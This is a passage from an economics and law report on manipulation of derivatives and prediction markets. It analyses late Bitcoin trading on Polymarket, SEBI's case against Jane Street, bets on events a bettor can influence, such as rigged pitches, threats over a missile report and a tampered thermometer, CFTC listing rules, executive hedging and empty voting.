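The comparison between rounds after the launch is stronger evidence, because something else could have changed in the Bitcoin market around the time of the launch. In about 6 percent of rounds, the contract was still trading between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. A push is most likely to change the outcome in these rounds, and their final burst of order flow was about 3.9 times as large as in other rounds. About a quarter of the price movement then reversed. Since the rest persisted, ordinary trading probably accounts for much of the late movement even in close rounds.

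### Overturned bets

Dai and colleagues looked for the rounds in which a push was most likely by comparing order flow in the final ten seconds with the typical flow earlier in the same round. They flagged the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 rounds, in which the final flow was at least 16 times the typical amount. The cutoff is a convention, so the number of flagged rounds doesn't estimate how many were manipulated. Flagged rounds were more common when a given order moved the price further. About 44 percent of flagged rounds fell on weekends, compared with 27 percent of other rounds.

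Late orders in flagged rounds often favoured the side that the market expected to lose. That side then won far more often than usual:

| Market's confidence in the favourite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins, flagged rounds with late orders in its favour | Underdog wins, unflagged rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
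| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

In the bottom row, late trading overturned a nearly certain bet one time in three. A bet on the underdog that costs less than 10 cents and has a one-in-three chance of winning returns several times the stake on average.

These figures are strong evidence that late trades can decide the bets, but weaker evidence about motive. A large order against the favourite helps the underdog whatever the trader's reason, and many unflagged rounds had no large order in either direction. The reversals and the extra flow in close rounds are better evidence of motive.

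### Who won and who lost

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each wallet, or trading account. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged rounds and made at least $2,000 across them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. They identified manipulators by realised profits and didn't observe intent. The Binance records show the price, size and direction of each trade but not who made it, so they can't be used to link a winning wallet to a late Bitcoin order.

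| Group | Wallets | Profit in flagged rounds | Profit in other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

(Market makers are traders who continuously offer to buy and sell. These profits are before fees.)

Some of this pattern follows from the method, because one trader's gain is another's loss, so separating out a group of winners leaves everyone else with an equal loss. The 821 wallets roughly broke even in other rounds, which suggests that they weren't simply better at predicting Bitcoin, but the same would be true of wallets that had been lucky in the flagged rounds. The split of losses between market makers and retail traders is more informative. Market makers lost relatively little, and the study found that they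 withdrew many of their offers towards the end of close rounds. Retail traders took most of the loss, about $4,700 per flagged round, compared with about $220 in other rounds.

Dai and colleagues also built a model in which ordinary bettors lose even when no manipulator is present in their round. Suppose Bitcoin falls early on, and then a genuine buyer arrives near the end. Without manipulators around, the purchase would bring the price back to the threshold and give "up" bettors an even chance. Dealers who suspect a push raise their price by less, so Bitcoin finishes below the threshold. In the paper's numerical example, a contract that costs 50 cents wins 47 percent of the time. The dealers' caution also makes Bitcoin cheaper to buy late in the round, so a market can look healthier by the usual measures of trading cost while its price becomes less informative. (Hanson and Oprea's argument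 that manipulators improve accuracy concerns a different case, in which they distort the forecast and not the event it predicts.)

### Could the late orders be hedges?

A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. This hedging might unintentionally push the price over the threshold. Dai and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting hedging as the main explanation.

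When a contract trades above 90 cents or below 10, the outcome looks nearly certain and a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so there is almost nothing to hedge. Yet many of the overturned bets were in these rounds. Hedging could have added to a price move once Bitcoin came close to the threshold, but it is unlikely to have started one.

The other reason is timing. Market makers' exposure grew steadily during a round, reaching about 1,350 contracts by the start of the final ten seconds. Someone hedging that exposure would normally buy Bitcoin as it grew. But net purchases on Binance were still close to zero after 215 seconds, and about $1.7 million of Bitcoin was bought in the last ten seconds.

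The timing argument is less decisive for close rounds. As time runs out, smaller and smaller price moves can decide the result, so a near-even contract needs a larger hedge. A rough calculation from Bitcoin's median price move suggests that fully hedging 1,350 near-even contracts with ten seconds left would take about $3 million of Bitcoin, so the burst was small enough to be a hedge. But a market maker who hedged throughout would already have needed several hundred thousand dollars of Bitcoin by the 215-second mark, and that buying is missing. Hedges left until the last moment may explain some of the flow in close rounds, but they don't explain the overturned favourites.

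### Longer contracts and averaged prices

Polymarket had launched a fifteen-minute version of the contract in October 2025, with the same settlement rule. Automated traders may favour round times even without such a contract, so Dai and colleagues compared quarter-hour marks with other five-minute marks, before and after that launch. The fifteen-minute contract raised order flow in the final ten seconds by only about 7 percent. It had no detectable effect on the size of price moves, and no reversal followed. A lack of money at stake doesn't explain the difference, because this was the most heavily traded of Polymarket's short-term Bitcoin contracts at the time.

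A longer contract gives the price more time to move away from the threshold, so a push changes the outcome less often. This probably explains only part of the difference. If prices follow a random walk, tripling the length reduces the chance of finishing close to the starting price by only about 40 percent, while the effect on order flow fell from 50 percent to 7. The fifteen-minute figure also comes from the months before the five-minute contracts launched, when fewer traders may have learned the technique.

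A change in the settlement rule provided a better test. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported it in mid-July. On 30 July, Polymarket announced that it would stop settling on a single price. It used a 30-second average for the five-minute contract for a week, then switched to a 60-second average on 14 August. Moving the price only in the last ten seconds now shifts the settlement price a sixth as much as it did under the single-price rule.

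| | Single price (20 May–6 August) | 60-second average (14 August–31 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra order flow in the final ten seconds, compared with 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Underdog wins after late orders in its favour, favourite at 90–100% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Underdog wins in unflagged rounds, favourite at 90–100% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profits of the same 921 wallets in flagged rounds | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

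The 921 wallets met the profit test in the 79 days before the switch, and only 323 of them traded in the 79 days after it. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat under any rule, since some past winners were lucky. Overturned bets also fell partly because a late order now has less effect on the average. Neither point explains why people placed fewer late orders. Before the switch, the final burst was about 3.3 times as large in close rounds as in others, and afterwards there was no detectable difference. The late orders evidently depended on the settlement rule. But averaging also reduces the need for last-minute hedges, so this test can't fully separate hedging from manipulation in close rounds.

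A manipulator could respond by pushing the price for the whole minute, though this is expensive if other traders keep bringing it back. Dai and colleagues found that some order flow had moved to earlier in the minute, but it wasn't concentrated in close rounds, and there was little evidence of a new form of manipulation.

In the futures example, if averaging makes a late push count for a sixth as much, the trader's best profit falls from $40,500 to about $220. A trader with six times as many futures could still make $40,500, though, so averaging works best alongside limits on position size. Dai and colleagues also suggest capping positions, randomising the closing time or taxing Bitcoin trades made around settlement.

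Some exchanges already settle similar contracts using averages or auctions. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on an average over the final 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's fixed-payout options on the Nasdaq-100 index, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved in April 2026, last at least a week and settle in the exchange's closing auction. That auction combines orders from many participants, which makes its price hard to move.

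### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, an American trading firm, of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. SEBI's interim order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), covers 18 days on which index options expired. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. Options trading on these days far exceeds trading in the stocks. On 17 January 2024, the day SEBI analysed most closely, turnover in Bank Nifty options was 353 times turnover in the underlying shares, after adjusting for how strongly each option responds to the index.

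SEBI describes two stages that day. The amounts in dollars use the exchange rate in Fortune (2025), at about 85 rupees to the dollar.

| | Bank stocks and their futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Net purchases of ₹43.7 billion ($515 million) | Bets on a fall, equivalent to selling ₹321 billion ($3.8 billion) of the index |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold almost all of these holdings, at a loss | Closed some positions and held the rest to expiry |

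The options position was 7.3 times as large as the position in stocks and futures. If the index fell 1 percent, the firm would initially lose about $5 million on the stocks and futures and gain about $38 million on the options. The firm made ₹7.35 billion, or about $87 million, on Bank Nifty options that day.

This differs from Kumar and Seppi's method because the alleged push came while the firm was still building its derivative position. SEBI argues that the morning purchases propped up the index, so the firm could buy puts cheaply and sell calls at high prices, and that its afternoon sales then pushed the index down. SEBI alleges this pattern on 15 of the 18 days. On the other three, it alleges what it calls "extended marking the close", in which trades influence the index near the end of an expiry day. This is much closer to Kumar and Seppi's method. SEBI also reports the closing strategy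 on three days in May 2025, after the exchange had warned the firm in February.

From January 2023 to March 2025, Jane Street made ₹433 billion ($5.1 billion) on Indian index options and lost ₹77 billion ($0.9 billion) on stocks, stock futures and index futures. These totals cover all its trading in these instruments on the exchange, not just the disputed trades. SEBI puts the unlawful gains at ₹48.4 billion ($570 million). It chose most of the days it examined from the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, so high profits on those days aren't independent evidence of manipulation. SEBI also writes in its order that trading profits alone don't indicate illegality.

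The strongest evidence in the order is the mismatch in size between the firm's stock and options positions, and their timing. Innocent arbitrage can also involve buying stocks while selling the index through options, but the two positions should be roughly equal. In the first eight minutes of trading on 17 January, the firm bought about $67 million of the six largest bank stocks and their futures. The index rose by more than 600 points, and the firm built a bearish options position 15 times as large as its purchases. The firm could still have been combining arbitrage with a separate bet that the index would fall, so the mismatch doesn't prove why it bought the stocks.

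SEBI's measure of price impact is less convincing. It adds up the differences between the price of each trade and the price of the trade before. By this measure, Jane Street's morning share purchases pushed the index up by about 49,000 points and everyone else pushed it down by slightly more, when the index stood at only about 47,000. A buyer who repeatedly pays the asking price scores highly even if the price falls straight back each time, so the totals don't estimate where the index would have been without the firm.

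Jane Street denies manipulation and told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that SEBI's and the exchange's own examinations had found no evidence of it (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). The firm wants SEBI to hand over order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that it had already supplied the material it relied on, and that the counterparties' identities were irrelevant because it hadn't alleged collusion.

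SEBI barred Jane Street's Indian and Asian trading entities from the market, then lifted the ban after the firm placed the disputed ₹48.4 billion in escrow. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported that the tribunal heard the dispute over records on 21 October 2026 and reserved its decision. SEBI told the tribunal that its investigation was still under way, so the allegations in the interim order remain unproven.

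## Bets on events that the bettor can cause

Most of the people in the last section had to trade an asset, such as wheat, bank stocks or Bitcoin, to change what their derivatives paid. Many event contracts pay on something a person can change without trading, such as a pitch in a baseball game or attendance at a speech. Outcome manipulation means changing the event that decides a bet, or the reading that records it, in order to win. It differs from pushing up a contract's price to mislead people, which loses the trader money if the event doesn't happen.

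*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) calls a contract "corruption-prone" if potential traders can materially influence the event it pays on. The danger grows as the contract gets narrower. One player can give away the first penalty but can't control a team's record over a season. Narrow acts also tend to have small incentive margins. For example, a pitcher who deliberately throws one bad pitch barely changes his team's chance of winning.

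### The assassination-market argument

In July 2003 the press reported on the Policy Analysis Market, a project funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research arm. Traders would have forecast events in the Middle East, including coups and assassinations. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that traders might profit from such events and so have a reason to cause them, and the government cancelled the project within days. Macey and Enriques think the objection was right for some contracts, such as one on a biological attack on Israel, but not for others, such as one on regime change in Iran.

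Suppose a contract pays $1 if a named official dies this year, and it trades at 2 cents. Someone who bought a million contracts for $20,000 and then killed the official would gain $980,000. This is a real danger only if four conditions hold.

The market must offer the killer enough profit to outweigh the expenses and risks of the killing, including prison. That profit depends on how much other people will bet at a low price, not on the total amount traded, because a large purchase pushes the price up.

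The killer must be able to collect without being caught. Polymarket's public record of trades shows wallets but not names. However, Macey and Enriques point out that a new account with a six-figure position in a 10-cent contract is conspicuous, and that investigators can trace the source of its money. After a murder, the police would have reason to look for the winners, so anonymity is probably weakest for bets large enough to pay for a killing.

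Someone must also be able and willing to kill the official. Very few people would do this for money, but those who run or fund the market don't have to find them, because the offer is open to everyone, including the official's bodyguards.

A contract that pays out if an official dies also needs sellers. Most sellers would think the official is likely to survive. But people who want the official dead could also sell these contracts, since they lose money only if the official dies. Their bets would work as conditional payments to the killer through the exchange.

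### Whether prices limit the incentive

Defenders of prediction markets reply that other traders will allow for this danger. Suppose one trader can secretly decide an event either way at no cost, and each winning contract pays $1. If a "yes" contract costs 20 cents, she buys it, causes the event and gains 80 cents. If "yes" costs 80 cents, she buys "no" for 20 cents, prevents the event and gains the same amount. Traders who expect this will move the price towards 50 cents, where she gains only 50 cents per contract. The price then gives no information about whether the event will happen, because she could choose either side.

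This caps her gain per contract but still lets her double her money. As with Ana's contract, the incentive would disappear if her counterparties knew what she could do, but usually they don't. Suppose traders think there is a 5 percent chance that a killer is betting on the official's death, and a 2 percent chance that the official dies otherwise. The contract is then worth 6.9 cents, and a killer who buys at that price still gains 93 cents. The price reflects the average risk of manipulation, so a manipulator pays little extra when manipulators are rare.

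The argument for a price of 50 cents also assumes that bettors can influence the event equally well in both directions, but a killer who can cause a death can't guarantee survival. A price of 60 cents might deter someone who needs to make at least 50 cents per contract. But if it deterred everyone, the contract would be worth only 2 cents and nobody would pay 60, so the price can't settle at a level that reliably prevents manipulation. The number of contracts other people will sell cheaply limits manipulation more than the price does.

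People who bet on their own conduct can also mislead the market about their plans. George Santos, a former congressman, traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. According to Macey and Enriques, the CFTC found that he posted misleading messages about his plans at the same time, to move the price in his favour. He settled with the CFTC in July 2026.

### Why people take such bets

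Eliaz and Spiegler (2009), in *Bargaining over bets*, use differences of opinion to explain why anyone would bet against a person who can decide the result. In standard theory, people who start with the same beliefs won't bet against each other, because an offer to bet suggests that the other side knows something. But a Mets fan and a Yankees fan can read the same commentary, know each other's views and still disagree, so both expect to gain from a bet.

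This example adapts one from an earlier version of the paper, *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade* (2006). Cara owns a café and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her neighbourhood will boom. Dan puts the chance at 40 percent. Only Cara will be able to tell from her sales whether the boom has come, so they bet on whether she opens a second café. Opening it would earn her an extra $10,000 in a boom and lose her $6,000 otherwise.

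Suppose Dan pays Cara $3,000 if she opens the café, and she pays him $3,000 if she doesn't. If she opens it only in a boom, she expects to gain $1,200 from the bet and he expects to gain $600. Both would expect to gain more from a larger bet if she still opened only in a boom. But Cara already gets $6,000 more from the bet by opening the café than by not opening it, which just offsets her loss from opening without a boom. With any larger stake, she would open it whatever happened and Dan would be sure to lose, so he refuses to bet more.

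Cara's incentive margin therefore limits the size of the bet that Dan will accept. If Dan were the optimist, they would swap sides, and the limit would be $5,000 each, because Cara would lose $10,000 by staying closed in a boom. The two may also fail to agree on the best bet if neither knows what the other believes. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that agreement is possible in more cases when the two costs of manipulation, here $6,000 and $10,000, are closer together.

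Dan can protect himself because he knows who Cara is, what manipulation would cost her and how much she has bet. Sellers on an anonymous exchange know none of this. A thousand strangers could each sell Cara a small contract without realising that her total stake had passed the safe limit. The exchange might be able to cap her total stake, unless she spreads her bets across several accounts.

### When the traders also decide the result

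In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das study a market in which the traders determine the outcome. Their model fits an earlier experiment in which students traded on the ratings that students would give their instructors.

Two students, Alice and Bob, each have a private opinion of an instructor, either good or bad. The market predicts their average vote, with a good rating counted as 100 percent and a bad one as 0. The price starts at 50 percent. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and then both vote. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes honestly. An automated market maker pays each trader for improving the forecast. The numbers below use the quadratic rule with *a* set to $100, as in Hanson's market.

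Once Alice has raised the price, she earns more if the average vote is high, so she will vote "good" whatever she thinks. Bob can see this from the price. He can vote "good" and move the price to 100, or vote "bad" and move it to 50. Either way, he knows the final result before he trades.

| Alice moves the price to | Bob gains by voting "good" | Bob gains by voting "bad" | Alice's resulting gain |
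|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $9.00 | $4.00 | $16.00 |
| 75% | $6.25 | $6.25 | $18.75 |
| 80% | $4.00 | $9.00 | −$9.00 |

If Alice is sure that Bob will trade, she stops at 75 percent, the highest price at which he will still vote with her. (Bob is indifferent at that price, and in the model he then votes with her.) Together they take the maximum of $25 from the market maker, and Alice gets three quarters of it. Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although Alice and Bob never have to speak to each other. The final price perfectly forecasts the rating, but the rating no longer reflects what either of them thinks of the instructor. Traders who account for manipulation in their prices can't prevent this, because the market maker has committed to trade with everyone.

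In the other kind of equilibrium, Bob probably won't trade, and Alice has to predict his honest vote. Suppose he is certain not to trade and she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that his opinion is "good". She then votes "good" and moves the price to 87.5 percent, her true expectation of the average vote. As long as her own opinion affects her guess about his, an observer can work out her opinion from the price. But her vote may be dishonest, because she votes the way she expects Bob to vote.

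A small chance that Bob will trade is enough to produce the collusive equilibrium. The threshold is about 5 percent in this example, and under the quadratic rule it never exceeds about 13 percent, whatever Alice believes about Bob's opinion. But the model gives each of them half the vote, and Chakraborty and Das expect the incentive to manipulate to be weak where each person has little effect on the outcome, as in a large election. The model is a better guide to small groups, such as a committee or a software team betting on its own release date. Similar incentives arise when holders of a blockchain token can both bet on a contract and vote on how to settle it.

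### A pitch, a missile report and a thermometer

Real cases tend to involve acts far less drastic than murder. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that bettors could win wagers on a pitch's speed or outcome. Macey and Enriques use the case to show why bets on single acts are so easy to rig. The pitcher has complete control over the pitch, and pitchers miss the strike zone so often that one deliberate miss looks normal. Fixing the winner of a game is harder because dozens of people affect it, but a player who can only shift the odds of winning can still make money over many bets.

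Bettors without influence may try to pressure someone who has it. On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, reported the impact in The Times of Israel. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that people had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles didn't count under the contract's rules, so people who had bet "no" wanted him to write that Israel had intercepted the missile and that only fragments had landed.

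The first emails politely asked for a correction. Someone then circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree to one. One bettor offered another journalist, an acquaintance, a share of his winnings if the journalist could persuade Fabian to change the report. On 15 March a man calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000, and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian. Haim also offered Fabian money and claimed that the bettors had found out exactly where Fabian lived and who his siblings were. Washington Post reporters reviewed a message that gave Fabian 90 minutes to change the story, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Fabian refused and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and said it would pass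 their details to the authorities.

The missile had already landed, so the bettors could change only how it was reported. Fabian, the journalist they threatened, had no bet and had never agreed to settle one. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) concludes that large stakes on a piece of reporting give people a reason to corrupt it. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings. An exchange can't prevent this just by banning reporters from trading, because someone else can place the bet and pay them.

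The measurement that settles a bet may also be easy to change. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 April 2026, the sensor's reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed different figures. Euronews (2026) reported that one user made almost €30,000 by betting on readings above 21°C when the consensus was 18°C. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) confirms that police opened an investigation. The popular theory that someone used a hairdryer was unverified at the time.

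According to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, the temperature sensor stood beside a public road, and traders had put the chance of such a high reading below 1 percent. At a price of 1 cent, a bet of about €300 would win €30,000. If someone did tamper with the sensor, the other traders clearly hadn't priced in that risk. They had good reason to think that nobody could control the weather, but the payout depended on a thermometer reading, which a person could change.

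### Knowledge and influence in the Maduro bets

In April 2026 federal prosecutors brought what Macey and Enriques describe as the first American criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. They accused Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, of using classified information about a covert operation to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom US forces captured in January. They allege that he made more than $400,000. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty.

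If the allegation is true, he profited from knowing about a raid that the government had already planned, and he would have made the same money if he had done nothing except place the bet. A bet starts to influence events when it gives someone a reason to act differently. The contract paid only if Maduro was out of power by 31 January, so a commander who held it would have had a reason to launch the raid before that date even if waiting was safer.

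A bet based on knowledge of an event can also affect that event unintentionally. Maduro might have taken a sudden rise in the price as a warning, but the suspicious bets cost an average of about 7.4 cents per dollar of payout and apparently didn't move the price much. Macey and Enriques would generally let people trade on private information because this makes prices more accurate, but not when doing so breaches a duty to keep it secret. They consider the alleged breach of public trust much more serious than any unfairness to other traders.

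### Which contracts exchanges may list

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a US exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can usually certify that its own contract meets this standard and list it without waiting for approval. A separate provision lets the CFTC block contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest (Mayer Brown, 2026). In 2011 the CFTC banned these categories by rule but didn't define them, and Cahill notes that nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

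In February 2026, the CFTC withdrew a 2024 proposal on event contracts. Its chairman, Michael Selig, called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation" in a statement quoted in Markets Media's *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal* (2026). In June, the CFTC published a new proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which would define gaming and set out when a contract "involves" one of the listed activities.

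In September the CFTC applied the manipulation standard more directly, warning exchanges about contracts on whether a person will say certain words, interact with someone or attend an event. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that exchanges must address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing these contracts. This leaves room for them if an exchange has adequate safeguards. As an example of the risk, Macey and Enriques mention the head of a large cryptocurrency exchange who ended an earnings call by reading out every word that people had bet he might say.

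Exchanges argue that they can police their own markets. Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told ABC News that his team compares traders' names with lists of campaign staff and has prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and had already passed that number for 2026 by the end of March. Such checks can catch a candidate who trades under his own name, but they are much less likely to catch a friend who trades for him or a stranger who can tamper with the thermometer used to settle a weather bet.

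Critics want the CFTC to do more. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argues that industry-friendly officials are misapplying the Commodity Exchange Act. Macey and Enriques propose a presumption against listing any contract that depends on a trader's own acts, a referee's judgement or a statement that one person controls. An exchange could overcome the presumption with safeguards such as position limits or independent verification. Macey and Enriques compare their proposal to Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774, which voided life insurance taken out by people with no interest in the insured person's survival, without waiting for a policyholder to commit murder.

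Macey and Enriques's proposal suits contracts on a single pitch or on one person's attendance. Banning these contracts does society very little harm, since hardly anyone needs the forecasts or uses the contracts as insurance. A ban also means that nobody has to prove why a pitcher missed. The two would still allow contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, even though a small committee makes those decisions, because businesses have real interest-rate risks to hedge.

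A ban makes less sense where the event is hard to control and only its measurement is easy to tamper with. Forecasts of the temperature in Paris are useful, and the exchange could have protected its contract by using more sensors. If the contract had settled on the median of five thermometers in different places, a bettor would have had to heat at least three of them to control the result.

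## Owners, lenders and managers who no longer bear the consequences

Companies usually give control to people who will bear the consequences of how they use it. Shareholders vote because their wealth depends on the company's decisions. Lenders negotiate with a struggling borrower because they lose money if it collapses, and boards pay managers partly in stock so that they care about its price. Side markets let all of these people pass the financial risk to others while keeping their control. Unlike the bettors in the last section, who acquired a reason to misbehave, a manager who hedges her stock loses a reason to work hard.

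### Managers who sell their exposure

Eva runs a company and receives a share *b* of its profit on top of her salary. Each unit of effort *e* adds $1 million to profit, and effort costs her the equivalent of *ce*²/2 in millions of dollars. She maximises *be − ce*²/2, so she chooses

*e = b/c*

With *b* at 10 percent and *c* at 0.01, she puts in 10 units of effort. Suppose she sells a share *h* of the profit to a bank for a fixed sum. She then keeps only *b − h* of any profit she adds, so her effort falls to (*b − h*)/*c*.

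| Share of profit sold | Effort | Profit added | Shareholders' part | Eva's loss if the bank pays a fair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $10 million | $9 million | – |
| 1% | 9 | $9 million | $8.1 million | $5,000 |
| 6% | 4 | $4 million | $3.6 million | $180,000 |
| 10% | 0 | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |

A fair price here allows for her lower effort. If the bank wrongly expects 10 units of effort, it pays $600,000 for 6 percent of the profit, and she ends up $180,000 better off. If it foresees 4 units, it pays only $240,000, and she ends up $180,000 worse off.

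A well-informed counterparty was enough to stop Ana from buying her contract on the auction price, but it isn't enough to stop Eva from selling, because profit also depends on luck and she may be willing to give up some money to avoid that risk. She will probably sell at least a little, since selling 1 percent removes a tenth of her exposure and costs her only $5,000, although it costs the shareholders $900,000.

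One way for an executive to hedge is a zero-cost collar. For a $100 share, she might buy a put option that covers losses below $90 and pay for it by selling a call option that gives up gains above $115. She keeps the share and its vote, but changes in its price affect her wealth only between $90 and $115. CFA Institute's *The Ethics of Hedging by Executives* (2013) lists reasons for hedging shares instead of selling them, including postponing capital gains tax, avoiding a bad signal to investors and getting around restrictions on sales.

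*Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon, 2001) found that collars and equity swaps reduced insiders' effective ownership by about 25 percent on average. If Eva sold a quarter of her exposure, her effort would fall by a quarter. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2009) collected data on more than 2,000 hedges by executives, directors and large owners between 1996 and 2006, and found that hedging was growing.

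It is less clear that hedging makes managers work less. The 2009 paper found that share prices reversed after two types of hedge, but the same pattern would appear if executives hedged because they knew bad news was coming. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2015), in *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?*, favour this explanation for collars and forward sales, which insiders seem to time strategically. They appear to use exchange funds, which pool the shares of many owners, mainly to diversify.

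### What shareholders can do about hedging

Shareholders who expect Eva to sell 6 percent of the profit could give her 16 percent, leaving her with 10 percent after the sale. *Hedging Executive Compensation Risk* (Dye, 2016) shows that firms that correctly anticipate hedging will tie pay more closely to performance in the contract in this way. An outsider who reads only the contract will then overestimate how much the manager has at stake.

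If shareholders could see every trade a manager makes, they could forbid hedging. *Managerial Hedging and Portfolio Monitoring* (Bisin, Gottardi and Rampini, 2008) studies the case where shareholders can check a manager's portfolio, but doing so is expensive. In the main version of the model, shareholders who discover a hedge can seize what it pays but can't cut the manager's salary. They should therefore check only when the firm has done badly, because that is when a hedge pays out money they can seize.

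After bad results, owners should pay more to a manager they don't check than to one they check and find has no hedge. A hedge helps the manager only if nobody finds it, so higher pay when she isn't checked gives her less reason to buy one.

Pay should depend more on results when checking is more expensive. Buyers in the hedging market know that a hedged manager works less, so they pay little for a claim on her bonus for good results. She therefore loses more by selling a larger bonus. This remedy relies on buyers allowing for her lower effort, and it would be weaker if the buyer were a bank that still expected 10 units.

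Some hedging is harmless. Bisin and colleagues note that when tax rules favour performance pay, shareholders may give a manager more of it than they otherwise would and let her hedge the excess.

Insurers have long had a similar problem. If a company insures only half the value of a house, the owner still has a reason to prevent fires, but she loses that reason if she quietly insures the other half elsewhere. The economist Mark Pauly studied this kind of overlapping insurance in 1974. The insurers need to know her total cover, just as shareholders need to know a manager's total exposure.

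### Shareholders who vote without a stake

Corporate law generally gives shareholders votes in proportion to their economic ownership. *The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006) explains that this link gives shareholders a reason to vote well, makes takeovers possible and helps to justify managers' authority. Their companion article, *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership*, defines "empty voting" as holding more votes than economic ownership. Someone who owns 1,000 shares and has bet against 1,000 has 1,000 votes and nothing at stake. If she has bet against 3,000, she gains when the company does badly.

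The article also describes the reverse, which it calls "hidden (morphable) ownership". An investor holds an undisclosed economic stake without votes, but can often obtain the votes when needed.

A well-documented case of empty voting began in July 2004, when the drug company Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals. Mylan offered 0.9 of its own shares for each King share, a 61 percent premium. Perry Corp., an investment adviser, owned more than 4 million King shares. It bought more and also sold Mylan shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of replacing them at a lower price. Together, these positions would make money if the merger went through. In September an activist investor disclosed that he held 6.8 percent of Mylan's stock and opposed the deal.

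According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009), Perry then acquired 26.6 million Mylan shares, nearly 10 percent of the total, to vote for the merger. It bought 21 million of them from two banks and signed swaps under which the banks would cover any fall in the price and receive any rise. It offset the rest with its existing short positions.

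The shares were worth about $492 million, but the votes cost Perry only $5.76 million after financing costs and interest. By November, Perry stood to gain about $41.7 million if the merger went through. On these figures, the votes were worth buying if they raised the chance of a merger by more than about 14 percentage points. Perry had no reason to care whether Mylan was paying too much for King, although this mattered a great deal to Mylan's other shareholders.

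Perry also had the banks sell it the shares abroad or after hours, which kept the trades out of public records. Other investors therefore kept underestimating the support for the merger, and Perry could keep betting on it at favourable prices.

The merger collapsed for unrelated reasons after King had to restate its earnings. In 2009 Perry paid a $150,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, for disclosing its Mylan stake almost two months late. The penalty was not for voting without economic exposure.

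Scott (2007) reported on the radio programme Marketplace that Hu had found more than 20 cases in five years in which investors borrowed stock or hedged to influence a vote. Jill Fisch, a law professor, doubted that the practice was widespread, because managers can ignore most shareholder votes.

### Borrowed votes

An investor can also obtain votes by borrowing shares. The borrower becomes the owner and can vote, while the lender still gains or loses as the price changes because the borrower must return the shares. Whoever owns a share on the record date can vote at the later meeting, so borrowing it for that one day is enough.

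*Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) studied 6,764 record dates in 1998 and 1999 using the lending records of a large American bank. On average, the bank's loans rose from 0.22 percent of a company's shares on surrounding days to 0.275 percent on the record date. Yet borrowers paid almost nothing for the votes, as the average extra cost was very unlikely to exceed 56 cents per $1 million of shares.

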